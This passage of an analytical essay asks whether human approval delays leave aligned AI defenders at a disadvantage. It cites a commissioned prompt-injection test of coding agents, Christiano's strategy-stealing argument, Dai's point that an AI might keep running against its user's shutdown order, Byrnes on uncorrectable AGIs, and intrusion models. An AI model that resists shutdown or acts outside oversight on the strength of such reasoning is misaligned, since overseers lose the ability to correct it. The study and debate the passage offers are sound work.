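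Some protection comes from how developers trained the model and requires no check. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, hid malicious instructions in material that coding agents would read, and counted how often the agents carried them out. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. With permission checks off and no other safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09 per cent. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time when it had full access and 5.83 per cent of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer.

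So most of the Claude models' resistance came from something other than the run-time check, while GPT-5.6 Sol depended on the check much more. This is what we would expect if most alignment work can be done in advance, and if a developer who does less in advance has to do more later. But the evidence comes from one test that a competitor paid for. The testers had also tuned their attacks against an older Claude model rather than the ones they tested, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. A rival AI that adapted its attacks to the defender it faced would be harder to resist.

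### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more general reason to think aligned systems need not fall behind. His strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gives them a similar amount of flexible influence. By "flexible" he means that people can decide later what to do with the influence, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

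The name comes from game theory. In symmetrical games where an extra move can never hurt, the player who moves second can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy himself, and both players would be certain to win, which is impossible. The argument shows only that the same good strategies are open to both sides, and it doesn't involve either player copying the other's moves.

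Christiano applies the idea to a world where unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of resources and humans control 99 per cent. Humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gained influence as effectively as the AI did, humans would end up with 99 per cent of the influence.

The assumption implies that human strategies can be as fast as an unaligned AI's wherever speed decides the outcome. If the unaligned AI's strategy depends on responding within ten seconds, a matching human strategy must respond about as quickly or it will gain less. People could use such a strategy only if their own AI could act without waiting for them. The assumption is therefore a weak argument against anyone who thinks oversight is slow, since that person has no reason to accept it. It works better as a goal for developers, who would try to build aligned systems good enough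 to make it true. Christiano says that it "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on while studying how it could fail. He lists eleven ways it could fail, and thinks the most important is that people might be able to build capable AI but not aligned AI.

Three of the other failures bear directly on conflict, and one of them is recklessness. An AI that doesn't care whether the world survives can use dangerous strategies that a more careful side has to rule out. Christiano isn't very worried, because he thinks it is much easier to cause human extinction deliberately than by accident. But recklessness can also help an AI win smaller fights, where extinction isn't at stake. For example, a system that doesn't mind shutting down hospitals can attack a computer without checking whether it belongs to one.

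Humans' physical fragility is another problem. People need food and air and can catch diseases, so an AI with none of these vulnerabilities could threaten them with an engineered plague, and they could not make the same threat in return. Christiano notes that humans could also have the advantage, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure. An aligned defender that responds as quickly as its opponent still has more to protect, and faster approval would not change that.

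The last of the three is that people want to spend resources on living as well as on competing. If unaligned AI put all of its 1 per cent into gaining influence while humans put in only a tenth of their 99 per cent, the AI would account for about 9 per cent of the total effort. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which the majority might offset, for instance by taxing savers. That is a reasonable answer for a competition that lasts decades, but a one-time advantage may be enough to decide a conflict that lasts minutes.

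### Inheriting the user's mistakes

Wei Dai, who has written extensively about AI alignment, raised a different objection, that an AI that defers to its user will also respect the user's mistakes. Some resources, such as strategic locations or technologies that take years to develop, are valuable only to someone who plans well ahead, and a user may not realise he needs them. An unaligned AI with superhuman foresight would acquire them while the aligned AI followed its user's poorer plan.

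Christiano replied that he meant an AI that chooses the method itself, not one that carries out whatever plan its user has. The user would tell it to make him money and keep him in control of the business and its profits, rather than tell it to start a car company because he had heard that those were profitable. If the user understands that other agents are gathering more useful resources than his AI is, his AI serves him better by gathering those resources instead.

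Dai was not satisfied. He imagined playing chess against a superhuman AI. He would know that it was taking better positions, but he still wouldn't know which moves to make. He could only hand every decision to an AI of his own that played directly to win.

That would remove the delay, but it might also remove some of the player's control. Christiano wants the AI to satisfy the preferences its user would hold on reflection, which may differ from what the user says at the time. Dai pointed out that such an AI might keep running when its user tried to switch it off, if it concluded that the user would, on reflection, want it to continue. Christiano accepted that people's considered preferences might not favour an AI that accepts correction, but suggested that people may want to enforce that quality anyway, for robustness. A defending system built this way could act immediately and still obey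 an order to stop, which is the human-on-the-loop arrangement.

The importance of Dai's objection depends on how long the contest lasts. A company that wants an intruder off its network has a simple goal, and its AI needs little strategic guidance to pursue it for ten minutes. In a ten-year rivalry between states, the principals would have to decide what they were competing for, and their poor planning could do far more harm than slow approval.

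### A first strike that cannot be copied

Another critic of the assumption described a duel between two cowboys. The slower one plans to copy the faster one's strategy, but by the time he learns that the strategy was to shoot first, he has already been hit. This objection does not apply to Christiano's argument, because an aligned AI is supposed to find good strategies the same way its opponent does, at the same time or earlier, rather than by watching and imitating it.

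The critic then posed a harder case, in which a hostile AI, or a group of people using one, hides until it can kill almost everyone with a single strike that nobody can block. Humans have far more resources and could destroy the attacker by striking first, but they don't know it exists. The critic thought that current technology favours attackers so heavily that a group with 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of success.

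The estimate is only his opinion, but the logic is sound, and it limits what strategy-stealing can guarantee. But it is not a good argument against human approval. If the first detectable sign of the attack is the strike itself, the defender loses whether it responds in ten milliseconds or ten minutes. Speed could help only if there were earlier signs, such as unusual purchases or stolen computing power, and those might leave days or weeks to consult people. The defender's main problem would be noticing them.

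### When the good systems are too constrained

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic about the defenders. Byrnes argues that good artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which can do most kinds of mental work that people can, may fail to protect the world from bad ones if owners keep the good ones under ordinary constraints. People might then need to take extreme measures to prevent a catastrophe. They could stop anyone from building an AGI, by force if necessary, or rely on friendly AGIs that do not accept human correction. They could also build an enormous system of defences after an AGI had already caused a disaster.

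Relying on friendly AGIs that people can't correct is the most extreme form of doing oversight ahead of time. Such a system would never wait for permission, and its makers couldn't fix a mistake after release. All the oversight would have to happen in design and training, and it would have to succeed the first time. The results from auto mode don't come close to justifying that much confidence. Its classifier misread consent in some of the 52 cases, and it still had a person to fall back on.

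Byrnes considers all three courses unlikely, partly because safe and sufficiently powerful AGIs are hard to build. He also expects responsible people to be reluctant to use an AGI aggressively. Even an AI that predicted its owners' wishes perfectly and acted on them within a second could still do nothing, because its owners would not want it to attack.

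## The view that delay is a protection

On one view, delay helps keep both sides safe. People who say that human oversight makes a side lose, and people who say that oversight can happen ahead of time, both treat delay as a disadvantage. But an officer who takes two minutes to answer an apparent attack may learn in that time that there was no attack, and while she checks, her side does nothing that could alarm the other. Software that answers within a tenth of a second leaves no time for that check.

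Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, accept that speed helps on the battlefield but worry about its effect on strategic stability, in which neither side in a crisis feels pressure to strike first and war starts only if someone wants it. When that stability is under threat, they write, "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing". No one has yet observed two AI-controlled forces start a war by accident, so the evidence comes from Cold War false alarms, a stock-market crash and a few games.

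### How two fast systems escalate by accident

Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of armed drones close to each other during a political crisis. Each side has programmed its swarm to react within a split second, because it may lose any drones that wait. The exchange could go like this:

1. Sunlight glints off one of B's drones, and A's software classes it as the flame of a rocket.
2. A's drones scatter, and some turn towards B's to get into a firing position.
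3. B's software detects drones turning suddenly towards its own, which its programmers listed as a sign of attack, and B's drones fire.
4. A's software detects real shots, which seem to confirm its first reading, and A's drones fire back.
5. Officers on both sides look up at the first alert.

Only the first step involves a mistake. After that, both swarms do what their owners programmed them to do, and A's precautions bring about the attack that they were meant to guard against. UNU's *The Politics of Speed*, a 2026 article by Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University, describes a similar loop between systems that predict each other. One side's AI estimates a 70 per cent chance of aggression and starts defensive preparations. The other side's AI treats these as the prelude to an attack and prepares too, which makes the original forecast look correct. (The 70 per cent is only an example.)

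Whether such an exchange grows or dies down depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose that each response is *k* times as forceful as the action that provoked it, so that *n* responses multiply the force by *k*ⁿ. If *k* is 0.8, ten responses reduce the force to about a tenth. If *k* is 1.5, they multiply it by about 58. Speed does not change these results, but it determines how much happens before a person can step in. At a fifth of a second each, ten responses take two seconds. If an officer on each side needs two minutes to approve every response, the same ten take 20 minutes. If only one side requires approval, the exchange still takes about ten minutes, so supervision on one side slows both.

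Altmann and Sauer give the harmless example of an out-of-print biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in April 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, so each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent. The rise took weeks, which gave the sellers time to stop it, but the delay didn't help because they weren't checking the prices.

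*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls escalation "accidental" when a state does something without intending to, for example because a weapon malfunctions, and "inadvertent" when a state acts on purpose but doesn't know that it is crossing its adversary's red line. The drone exchange has elements of both, but it is simplest to call it accidental, since nobody decided on it. The paper also warns that a third party could hack one side's autonomous weapons to draw two enemies into a war. The victim of such an attack needs time to find out who was behind it.

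Engineers call a system tightly coupled when one event causes the next with little slack. Horowitz and colleagues define slack as the time, visibility and opportunity that people need to deal with the unexpected. Requiring an officer's approval adds time, but the system is still tightly coupled if the officer can't see what is going on or has no real power to refuse.

### The false alarm of 1983

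In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, was responsible for alerting the Soviet leadership to an attack. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", and the system gave its warning the highest level of confidence. Petrov thought the odds of a real attack were about even. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, which turned out to be true.

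If the alarm had triggered a launch automatically, nobody could have doubted it in time. But Petrov also had to be willing to distrust a warning that the system rated as certain, and another officer with the same few minutes might have passed it on. Even then, war might not have followed, because Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide what to do. This is one case, and much of what people know about it comes from Petrov himself.

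Altmann and Sauer add other Cold War false alarms, on both sides, with causes ranging from sunlight reflected off clouds to training tapes fed into a warning system by mistake. Each time, people double-checked and found the error, which they had time to do because bombers and cruise missiles took hours to arrive and ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes. That delay came from the distance between the two countries and was not designed as a safeguard. It would be much shorter for drones hovering beside each other.

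Horowitz and colleagues note that there are no known cases of accidental war, although accidents have often raised tensions. This may be because the safeguards work or because the world has been lucky. If a false alarm had led to nuclear war, few people would have survived to record it. We can't tell from the record how much more likely war would have been without the delay.

A counterexample from the same period is VRYAN, a KGB computer program that was supposed to warn Soviet leaders when a pre-emptive nuclear strike had become necessary. Intelligence officers tended to report information that fitted their leaders' belief that the United States wanted the ability to win with a first strike, and the program's assessments then strengthened that belief. In 1983, Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because it feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, was the start of an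 attack. This loop ran for years, slowly enough that people had plenty of time to question it, but most of them used that time to collect more evidence for what they already feared.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. That September, the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reported that a large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, bought some of the contracts and passed them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster. In one 14-second period,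 the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

Then an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

The five-second pause in futures trading is good evidence that a short break can interrupt a runaway interaction between machines, but weak evidence that delay makes room for human judgement. No person decided to stop trading at the time, because the exchange had authorised the pause in advance by writing a rule, and five seconds is hardly long enough for a trader to understand a crash. It was also a single event without a comparison, and the price might have turned at about that moment anyway. The pause applied only to the futures contract. Many individual shares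 kept collapsing, and over about 20 minutes the market carried out more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from where they had started. The exchanges were able to cancel those trades afterwards, but a missile strike cannot be reversed.

A financial exchange can halt trading for everyone at once. Altmann and Sauer point out that no authority above states can halt them in the same way. If only one army paused for five seconds, the other could use that time to shoot.

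### A wargame and a simulation

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by the US research institute RAND, describes a wargame about autonomous weapons. The players acted for governments in a future crisis in East Asia and could choose how much autonomy their forces had. RAND found that the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also used the autonomy settings to signal resolve, so that a force acting without close supervision served as a threat.

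That finding is more troubling than the escalation itself, because it gives governments a reason to want the danger. But the exercise was exploratory and used imaginary machines, and RAND did not replay the same crisis with slower machines for comparison. It shows that informed people find this kind of escalation plausible when they act it out, but not how often it would happen.

Language models can replay the same crisis many times, which makes comparison easier. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had several models play the leaders of nuclear powers, with a deadline in some games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games but became much more aggressive when a deadline meant it was about to lose. This fits the idea that fear of running out of time promotes escalation. But the games went turn by turn, so neither side could act faster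 than the other, and a deadline for winning is different from a shortage of time to think. A better test would vary how long a human adviser had to review each move.

Horowitz (2026) acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that no empirical evidence yet settles whether AI makes nuclear crises more or less stable. There are logical arguments on both sides.

### Why both sides might remove the safeguard

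Even if delay protects both sides, either might still give it up. A small game with invented numbers illustrates how this could happen.

Two rivals each choose whether to keep human supervision of their weapons. A side that drops supervision gains *g* from its extra speed, and its rival loses the same amount. Dropping it also adds a probability *a* of an accident in which each side loses *C*. If both drop it, their speed advantages cancel out and the two accident risks add together.

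If the rival keeps supervision, a side that drops it moves from 0 to *g* − *aC*. If the rival has already dropped it, the side moves from −*g* − *aC* to −2*aC*, which is again a change of *g* − *aC*. Each side therefore drops supervision exactly when *g* is greater than *aC*, whatever the other does, and both then lose 2*aC*. With *g* = 15, *a* = 1 per cent and *C* = 1,000, *aC* is 10 and the results are:

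| | B keeps supervision | B drops supervision |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps supervision | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −25, B: 5 |
| A drops supervision | A: 5, B: −25 | A: −20, B: −20 |

Both sides are better off if both keep human supervision than if both drop it, but each does better by dropping its own. This is because each side counts the harm an accident would do to itself and ignores the equal harm to its rival. The added speed brings the two sides no combined benefit, since whatever one gains from it the other loses.

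The outcome depends on what each side believes about *g* and *a*, and those beliefs may be wrong. Suppose speed is really worth only 5. Two governments that knew this would keep supervision, but if both believe speed is worth 15, they drop supervision and lose 20 each. Underestimating the risk of accidents leads to the same mistake. If *a* is really 2 per cent, *aC* is 20 and supervision is worth keeping, but governments that believe *a* is 1 per cent drop it and lose 40 each.

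Overestimating the risk can help if both governments do it. If the true risk is 1 per cent and both think it is 2 per cent, both keep supervision, and each avoids the loss of 20 it would have suffered with accurate beliefs. But if only one government overestimates the risk, that government loses 25 instead of 20.

Horowitz gives a reason to expect mistakes about *a* that change over time. He thinks militaries will at first trust a new technology too much, then too little once its failures disappoint them, and only later about the right amount. On this account, the worst time to drop supervision is the beginning, when enthusiasm is high and the systems are still unreliable. He also suggests that slightly too much distrust of an effective missile-warning system might be useful as a hedge against people deferring to it.

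Supervision is worth keeping if *a* is greater than *g*/*C*, so the more an accident would cost, the smaller the added risk needed to justify it. If an accident costs 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, an added risk of 0.0015 per cent is enough. This helps explain why nuclear powers are more cautious about automating nuclear launches than about automating drones. But nobody can measure a risk that small in advance. There is no large set of real nuclear attacks on which to train or test a warning system, so its makers must use simulated ones.

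Some countries also gain more from speed than others. Horowitz argues that countries most confident in their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as second-strike capability, have the least reason to take risks with automation. North Korea or Pakistan might find it more tempting than the United States. In the game, a country with vulnerable forces has a higher *g* and may drop supervision while its rival keeps it.

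The game also assumes that each unsupervised system adds its own risk of an accident, but the drone exchange required two fast systems. If accidents happen only when both sides have dropped supervision, and each side then loses 20 as before, a side facing an unsupervised rival does better to stay supervised and lose 15. But a side facing a supervised rival gains 15 by dropping supervision, so each side wants to drop it first and convince the other that it won't go back. RAND's players did something like this when they used autonomy to show resolve. This version may be closer to a real confrontation, and it gives each side even more reason to hurry.

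### Can automation give people more time?

Horowitz accepts that speed can put dangerous pressure on leaders, but he argues that automation could also relieve it. A missile's flight time is fixed, so if software recognises a launch sooner, leaders have longer to think. If they have 20 minutes and better software cuts the time needed to identify a launch from five minutes to one, they have 19 minutes left instead of 15. Horowitz hopes the extra time would let them reason carefully instead of relying on quick intuition, as people tend to do under pressure.

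Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, reply that people may spend the saved minutes checking the software. A good average record does not show that a particular alarm is genuine. AI systems sometimes make mistakes about images that no person would make, and it is often hard to find out how they reached a conclusion. If checking takes six minutes in the example, leaders have two minutes less than they had before. Amoroso and colleagues don't measure how long such checks take, so their argument makes the gain uncertain but doesn't rule it out.

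Even if Horowitz is right, his argument supports faster detection and interpretation, not faster decisions, so someone who wants human delay in the decision can accept it in full.

According to former Soviet officers, a partly automated nuclear command system called Perimeter was meant to relieve Soviet leaders of the pressure to fire on an uncertain warning. They could wait because the country would retaliate even if they were dead. Accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Horowitz and colleagues describe a network of sensors that leaders would switch on in a crisis to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If the system detected one and could not reach the military leadership, it would wait between about 15 minutes and an hour. If no order to halt arrived, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. But the system would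 also have bypassed most of the people who might have caught an error in it.

Horowitz also doubts that militaries will be as reckless as some warnings assume. Leaders don't like to give up control over escalation, and armed forces want weapons that work. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. These are good reasons to expect restraint over nuclear launches, but they apply less to drones and computer networks, where an accident seems tolerable until it spreads.

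People in the loop don't always use the delay. Horowitz and colleagues give the example of Patriot missile crews who trusted the machine and shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

### When only one side holds back

A country that keeps its delay while its rival removes its own may invite attack. If the rival believes it can destroy the country's forces before anyone approves a response, attacking looks less risky than it would against a faster defender. In the game, the side that holds back alone does worst. Robert Work recognised the problem in 2016, when he said that if a competitor turned out to be more willing to delegate authority to machines, the United States would have to decide how best to compete.

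The risk of delay depends on what the country could lose while it waits. If its missile submarines will survive an attack, it can take a day to decide on retaliation and still deter the attacker, but even two minutes may be too long if a single strike could destroy its ability to respond. The argument for matching a rival's speed is therefore much stronger for air defences than for nuclear retaliation. A country can also keep a longer delay if it makes its forces harder to destroy.

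Delay by one side could also create haste elsewhere. Horowitz and colleagues describe how a nuclear-armed state that fears losing a conventional war at machine speed might put its arsenal on higher alert, authorize field commanders to launch, or plan to strike first. Horowitz had examined how autonomous weapons affect crises and wartime escalation in *When Speed Kills* (2019), and in his later article he argues that the fear alone could produce these changes. An army that slows its drones for safety might then make its government more nervous about its nuclear weapons, and the added nuclear risk would outweigh the safety gained.

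This is a strong objection to unilateral delay, but it also shows why governments might want an agreement. Horowitz and colleagues observe that faster reactions can help a side when only it has them, but can harm everyone when both sides do. If both sides slowed down equally, neither would lose ground to the other.

### Proposals for a shared delay, and how to check them

An agreement to keep supervision needs a way to detect cheating, and the game suggests how reliable detection must be. With the numbers in the table, a side that secretly drops supervision gains 5 if its rival doesn't notice. If the rival notices and drops supervision too, both lose 20. When the probability of detection is *q*, the cheating side's expected gain is 5(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, or 5 − 25*q*, which is negative once *q* is above 20 per cent. If speed is worth 50 instead of 15, the threshold rises to about 67 per cent.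 In both cases, the rival must detect the cheating before the fast system has won the war.

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the most specific proposal. It calls for a US rule requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft. It would exempt defences against incoming rockets and shells, which may have only milliseconds to act, and commanders could waive it when they needed to.

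The figure comes mainly from studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers can't form even a basic picture of what is happening, and they keep improving until about seven seconds. For an upper limit, ARI cites combat research in which a delay of about ten seconds in updating positions made it harder to tell friend from foe. Driving is a loose analogy for choosing targets, and the combat research is about old data, not time to think. The lower limit is still useful, because it is hard to call an approval a decision if someone has only two seconds to approve a strike.

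Five seconds seems unlikely to be enough. Amoroso and colleagues rely on press reports, based on anonymous sources, that Israeli reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each target the Lavender system proposed, mainly to confirm that it was a man. That is about four times the minimum in ARI's rule. According to the same reports, the reviewers felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. An organisation can comply with a minimum review time and still reward reviewers for not using that time to scrutinise targets.

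ARI also concedes that if China or Russia fielded weapons without such a delay, the United States would be at a disadvantage. It proposes a national law, so it does not solve the problem in the game. Commanders would also be most likely to waive the delay in a crisis, when it would matter most. A national regulator could check compliance from the times in a weapon's records, but a rival government could not see those records.

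Altmann and Sauer would go further and ban weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. They acknowledge that such a ban would be very hard to verify. An autonomous weapon may look identical to a remotely controlled one and differ only in a single software setting. No government would let foreigners inspect that software, and even if one did, it could change the setting back minutes after they left.

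The proposed solution is to check for violations afterwards. Each weapon would carry a "glass box" that recorded what its sensors detected and its communications with its operator. The government would keep the record, but the box would store a hash, a short code computed from the record, together with the time of the order to attack. Any later change to the record would produce a different hash. If another country suspected a violation, it could demand the record, and an international body could check it against the stored hash.

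To check compliance with a minimum decision time, a record stored in the weapon could show when the machine recommended an attack and when the operator approved it, but not whether the operator thought about it in between. A government might also refuse to hand over the record, or say that the enemy had destroyed it along with the weapon. Since the check takes place after the attack, it deters cheating only if governments care about being caught later, which is plausible in a border clash but much less so in a war for survival.

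The United Nations University article suggests limiting how quickly military AI models can retrain without human oversight, so that two systems can't keep adjusting to each other unwatched. Such a limit would target the feedback loop directly, but retraining happens inside a data centre and would be even harder to observe than a weapon's settings.

A rule about distance would be easier to check, because radar can show where drones are without anyone inspecting their software. Altmann and Sauer mention a possible agreement to limit or prevent encounters between autonomous weapons, especially swarms, and to put nuclear weapons off limits as targets. Drones that stay 50 kilometres apart can't start shooting at each other within a second, so distance would restore some of the natural delay that saved people during the Cold War. Altmann and Sauer doubt that capable states would accept the loss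 of military power. Even so, a buffer zone in one tense area would require much less of states than a worldwide ban.

An agreed ceasefire of a few minutes after any unexplained clash would give officers time to find out what had happened, and each side could see whether the other had stopped firing. But an attacker could stage a clash to trigger the pause and use it to move its forces, so the agreement would also have to restrict movement.

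The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to prevent this kind of misunderstanding. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. Militaries would use it to share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. He sees some basis for such an agreement in a declaration on responsible military AI endorsed by 60 countries, and in the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control nuclear weapons. A hotline is easy to verify, since either side can call and see whether anyone answers. But it adds no delay, and it is useful only if the weapons on both sides leave someone time to call.

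## Models of intrusion and defence: when a delay decides the outcome

The harm done by a manager's four-minute approval delay depends on how much more time the intruder needs, and mathematical models of intrusion quantify this. Naval analysts use a separate tool, the salvo model, for missiles that arrive in batches. The intrusion model most directly relevant to speed is in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University. Lohn asks whether AI's speed and scale would help attackers or defenders more, and he offers his results as a starting point for debate.

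### Layers that block and layers that delay

Companies usually protect anything valuable from intruders with several layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls, restricted permissions and software that looks for odd behaviour. Lohn describes two ways such layers can work.

In a blockade, the defender hopes that at least one layer will hold. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, an attack gets through all of them with probability *p*ⁿ. The chance that at least one of *N* independent attacks gets through is

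1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ.

Weak layers of defence can be effective in combination. If five attackers each face ten layers, and each layer fails 43 per cent of the time, the chance that any attacker gets through all ten is about one in 1,000.

In a delay strategy, every layer gives way in the end, but each one takes the intruder a time τ to pass, and the defender may notice him and throw him out before he has passed them all. Lohn assumes that the defender detects intruders at a constant rate λ. In any short interval Δt, the chance of detection is λΔt, however long the intruder has already been inside. The chance that he remains unnoticed for a time *t* is then exp(−λ*t*). He needs a time *n*τ to pass all the layers, so he succeeds with probability

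exp(−λτ*n*).

If an intruder must pass ten layers that each delay it by ten minutes, and the detection rate is 0.1 a minute, the defender needs ten minutes on average to notice it. The intruder then has a 37 per cent chance of passing any one layer unnoticed, but only a 0.0045 per cent chance of passing all ten. For *N* independent attacks, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − exp(−λτ*n*))ᴺ, where λ is the detection rate, τ is the delay per layer and *n* is the number of layers. This is the blockade formula with exp(−λτ) in place of *p*.

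### Why relative speed matters most

Lohn calls the product λτ the defensive speed advantage, where λ is the rate at which the defender detects an intruder and τ is the time the intruder needs to pass one layer. In the example, the product equals 1. If both machines become 100 times faster, λ rises a hundredfold and τ falls to a hundredth, so the product stays the same and a single attack is just as likely to succeed as before.

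But an ejected intruder can now try again sooner. In the example, an attempt lasts about ten minutes, so one persistent attacker could make 144 attempts a day and would have a 0.65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With both sides 100 times faster, the attacker could make 14,400 attempts a day, and the chance would rise to 48 per cent.

Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which software flaws wait in a queue until someone either patches or exploits them. When flaws appear, attackers exploit and defenders patch four times as fast, the queue stays as long as before, but the number of exploits per unit of time rises from 2.06 to 8.24. If the defenders alone keep their old speed, it rises to 13.23. (The published rates look too low. Flaws arrive at 5 per unit of time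 and the defender can patch at most 2.5, so in the long run at least 2.5 must end in an exploit. The fourfold rise doesn't depend on the exact level.)

A few extra layers can offset a large increase in attacks. Five more layers would cut the daily risk in the example from 48 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Lohn calculates that when λτ is 1, about 20 layers hold the chance of any breach to one in 1,000 against millions of attacks. By the same formula, about 35 would do so against a trillion. (His expression for the number of attempts a fast attacker can make divides by the chance of passing a layer unnoticed, when it should apparently divide by the chance of detection. With λτ at 1, the correction changes the answer by about half a layer.) However, each layer tends to slow down or annoy the people who work on the network.

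A change in relative speed does far more damage. If only the attacker doubles his speed, λτ falls to 0.5 and his chance of passing ten layers rises from 0.0045 per cent to 0.67 per cent. For the defender, this is as bad as facing about 150 times as many attackers at the old speed. The defender needs 20 layers instead of ten to bring the attacker's chance back down to 0.0045 per cent.

The model offers good support for the claim that a slower defender is worse off, but its defender is slower only at noticing an intruder. It assumes that the defender removes an intruder as soon as he notices him, so it leaves out the time a human would take to approve the removal.

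### Adding a fixed delay

The following extension adds the gap. It is an illustration and not part of Lohn's paper. (He uses the letter *d* for something else.)

Let *d* be a fixed delay between detection and removal, such as the time a manager takes to approve it. The defender now has to notice the intruder at least *d* before he finishes, so only the first *n*τ − *d* of the attack counts. The intruder succeeds with probability

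exp(−λ(*n*τ − *d*)) if *d* is shorter than *n*τ, and 1 otherwise.

In the example, the attack takes 100 minutes. Waiting ten minutes for approval raises the intruder's chance of success from 0.0045 to 0.012 per cent, a difference few companies would notice.

Suppose both machines then speed up by the same factor while the manager still takes ten minutes. For contrast, the last column shows a safety constraint that halves the detection rate but causes no fixed delay. A check that makes the detecting software do twice as much computing might have that effect.

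| Speed of both machines | Length of attack | Intruder's chance, no delay | With ten-minute delay | With half the detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 minutes | 0.0045% | 0.012% | 0.67% |
| 2 times | 50 minutes | 0.0045% | 0.034% | 0.67% |
| 5 times | 20 minutes | 0.0045% | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| 8 times | 12.5 minutes | 0.0045% | 14% | 0.67% |
| 10 times | 10 minutes | 0.0045% | 100% | 0.67% |
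| 100 times | 1 minute | 0.0045% | 100% | 0.67% |

At the original speed, halving the detection rate adds about 86 times as much to the intruder's chance of success as waiting for the manager does. At ten times that speed, waiting for the manager guarantees the intruder's success, while halving the detection rate adds no more to the intruder's chance than it did before. A company that considered only the current effects of its safeguards would remove the one that halves detection and keep the one that guarantees the intruder's success at the higher speed.

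Adding layers is not a practical way to make up for slow approval. After the hundredfold speed-up, each layer holds the intruder for only six seconds, so the company would need 110 layers instead of ten to bring his chance back to 0.0045 per cent. Approval has to speed up too. If it took six seconds, the intruder's chance would again be 0.012 per cent.

Real people don't always take exactly ten minutes, and allowing for this softens the result. Suppose the wait averages ten minutes but varies at random in the same way as the time to detection. At the original speed, the intruder's chance of success is 0.05 per cent, about four times his chance against a constant wait, because some waits are very long. At 100 times the speed, he succeeds 91 per cent of the time instead of always, because the manager sometimes answers at once.

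The other change is to consult the manager less often. If software removes 49 intruders in 50 by itself and refers the fiftieth to the manager, an intruder at 100 times the speed succeeds about 2 per cent of the time. Pre-authorisation therefore restores most of the protection lost to the delay, unless the intruder knows what triggers a consultation, in which case its chance of success returns to 100 per cent.

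Lohn also models attackers who learn from failure. Once an attacker breaks a layer, it stays broken for him until the defender discovers him and repairs it. The number of attempts he has to make then protects the defender, since each one may give him away. Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers, 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5 per cent chance of detecting each attempt. The chance that any attacker gets through is below 5 per cent, and doubling the number of layers, the attempts per layer or the detection rate cuts it to one or two in 100 million.

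A fixed delay removes this protection too. Each attacker in the example needs about 285 attempts, and a machine that makes one every two seconds can make 300 in ten minutes. It could set off an alarm on its first attempt and still finish before the manager answered.

### Time that the intruder can't save

The table is based on the assumption that every part of an attack speeds up, but Lohn gives reasons to doubt this. Attackers already automate network scanning. Emails that trick people into giving away passwords work only when somebody reads them. Files travel no faster than the connection allows, and a disk takes the same time to encrypt whether a person or an AI gave the command.

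These limits matter as much as the manager's delay. Suppose that copying the files takes 15 minutes over the company's connection, whatever machine the intruder uses. After the hundredfold speed-up, the whole attack lasts 16 minutes, so the defender must notice him within the first six to remove him in time. At the faster detection rate, the intruder's chance is almost zero. If the copying takes five minutes, he always wins. As machines improve, the time they take approaches zero on both sides, and the outcome depends on whose remaining delays are longer.

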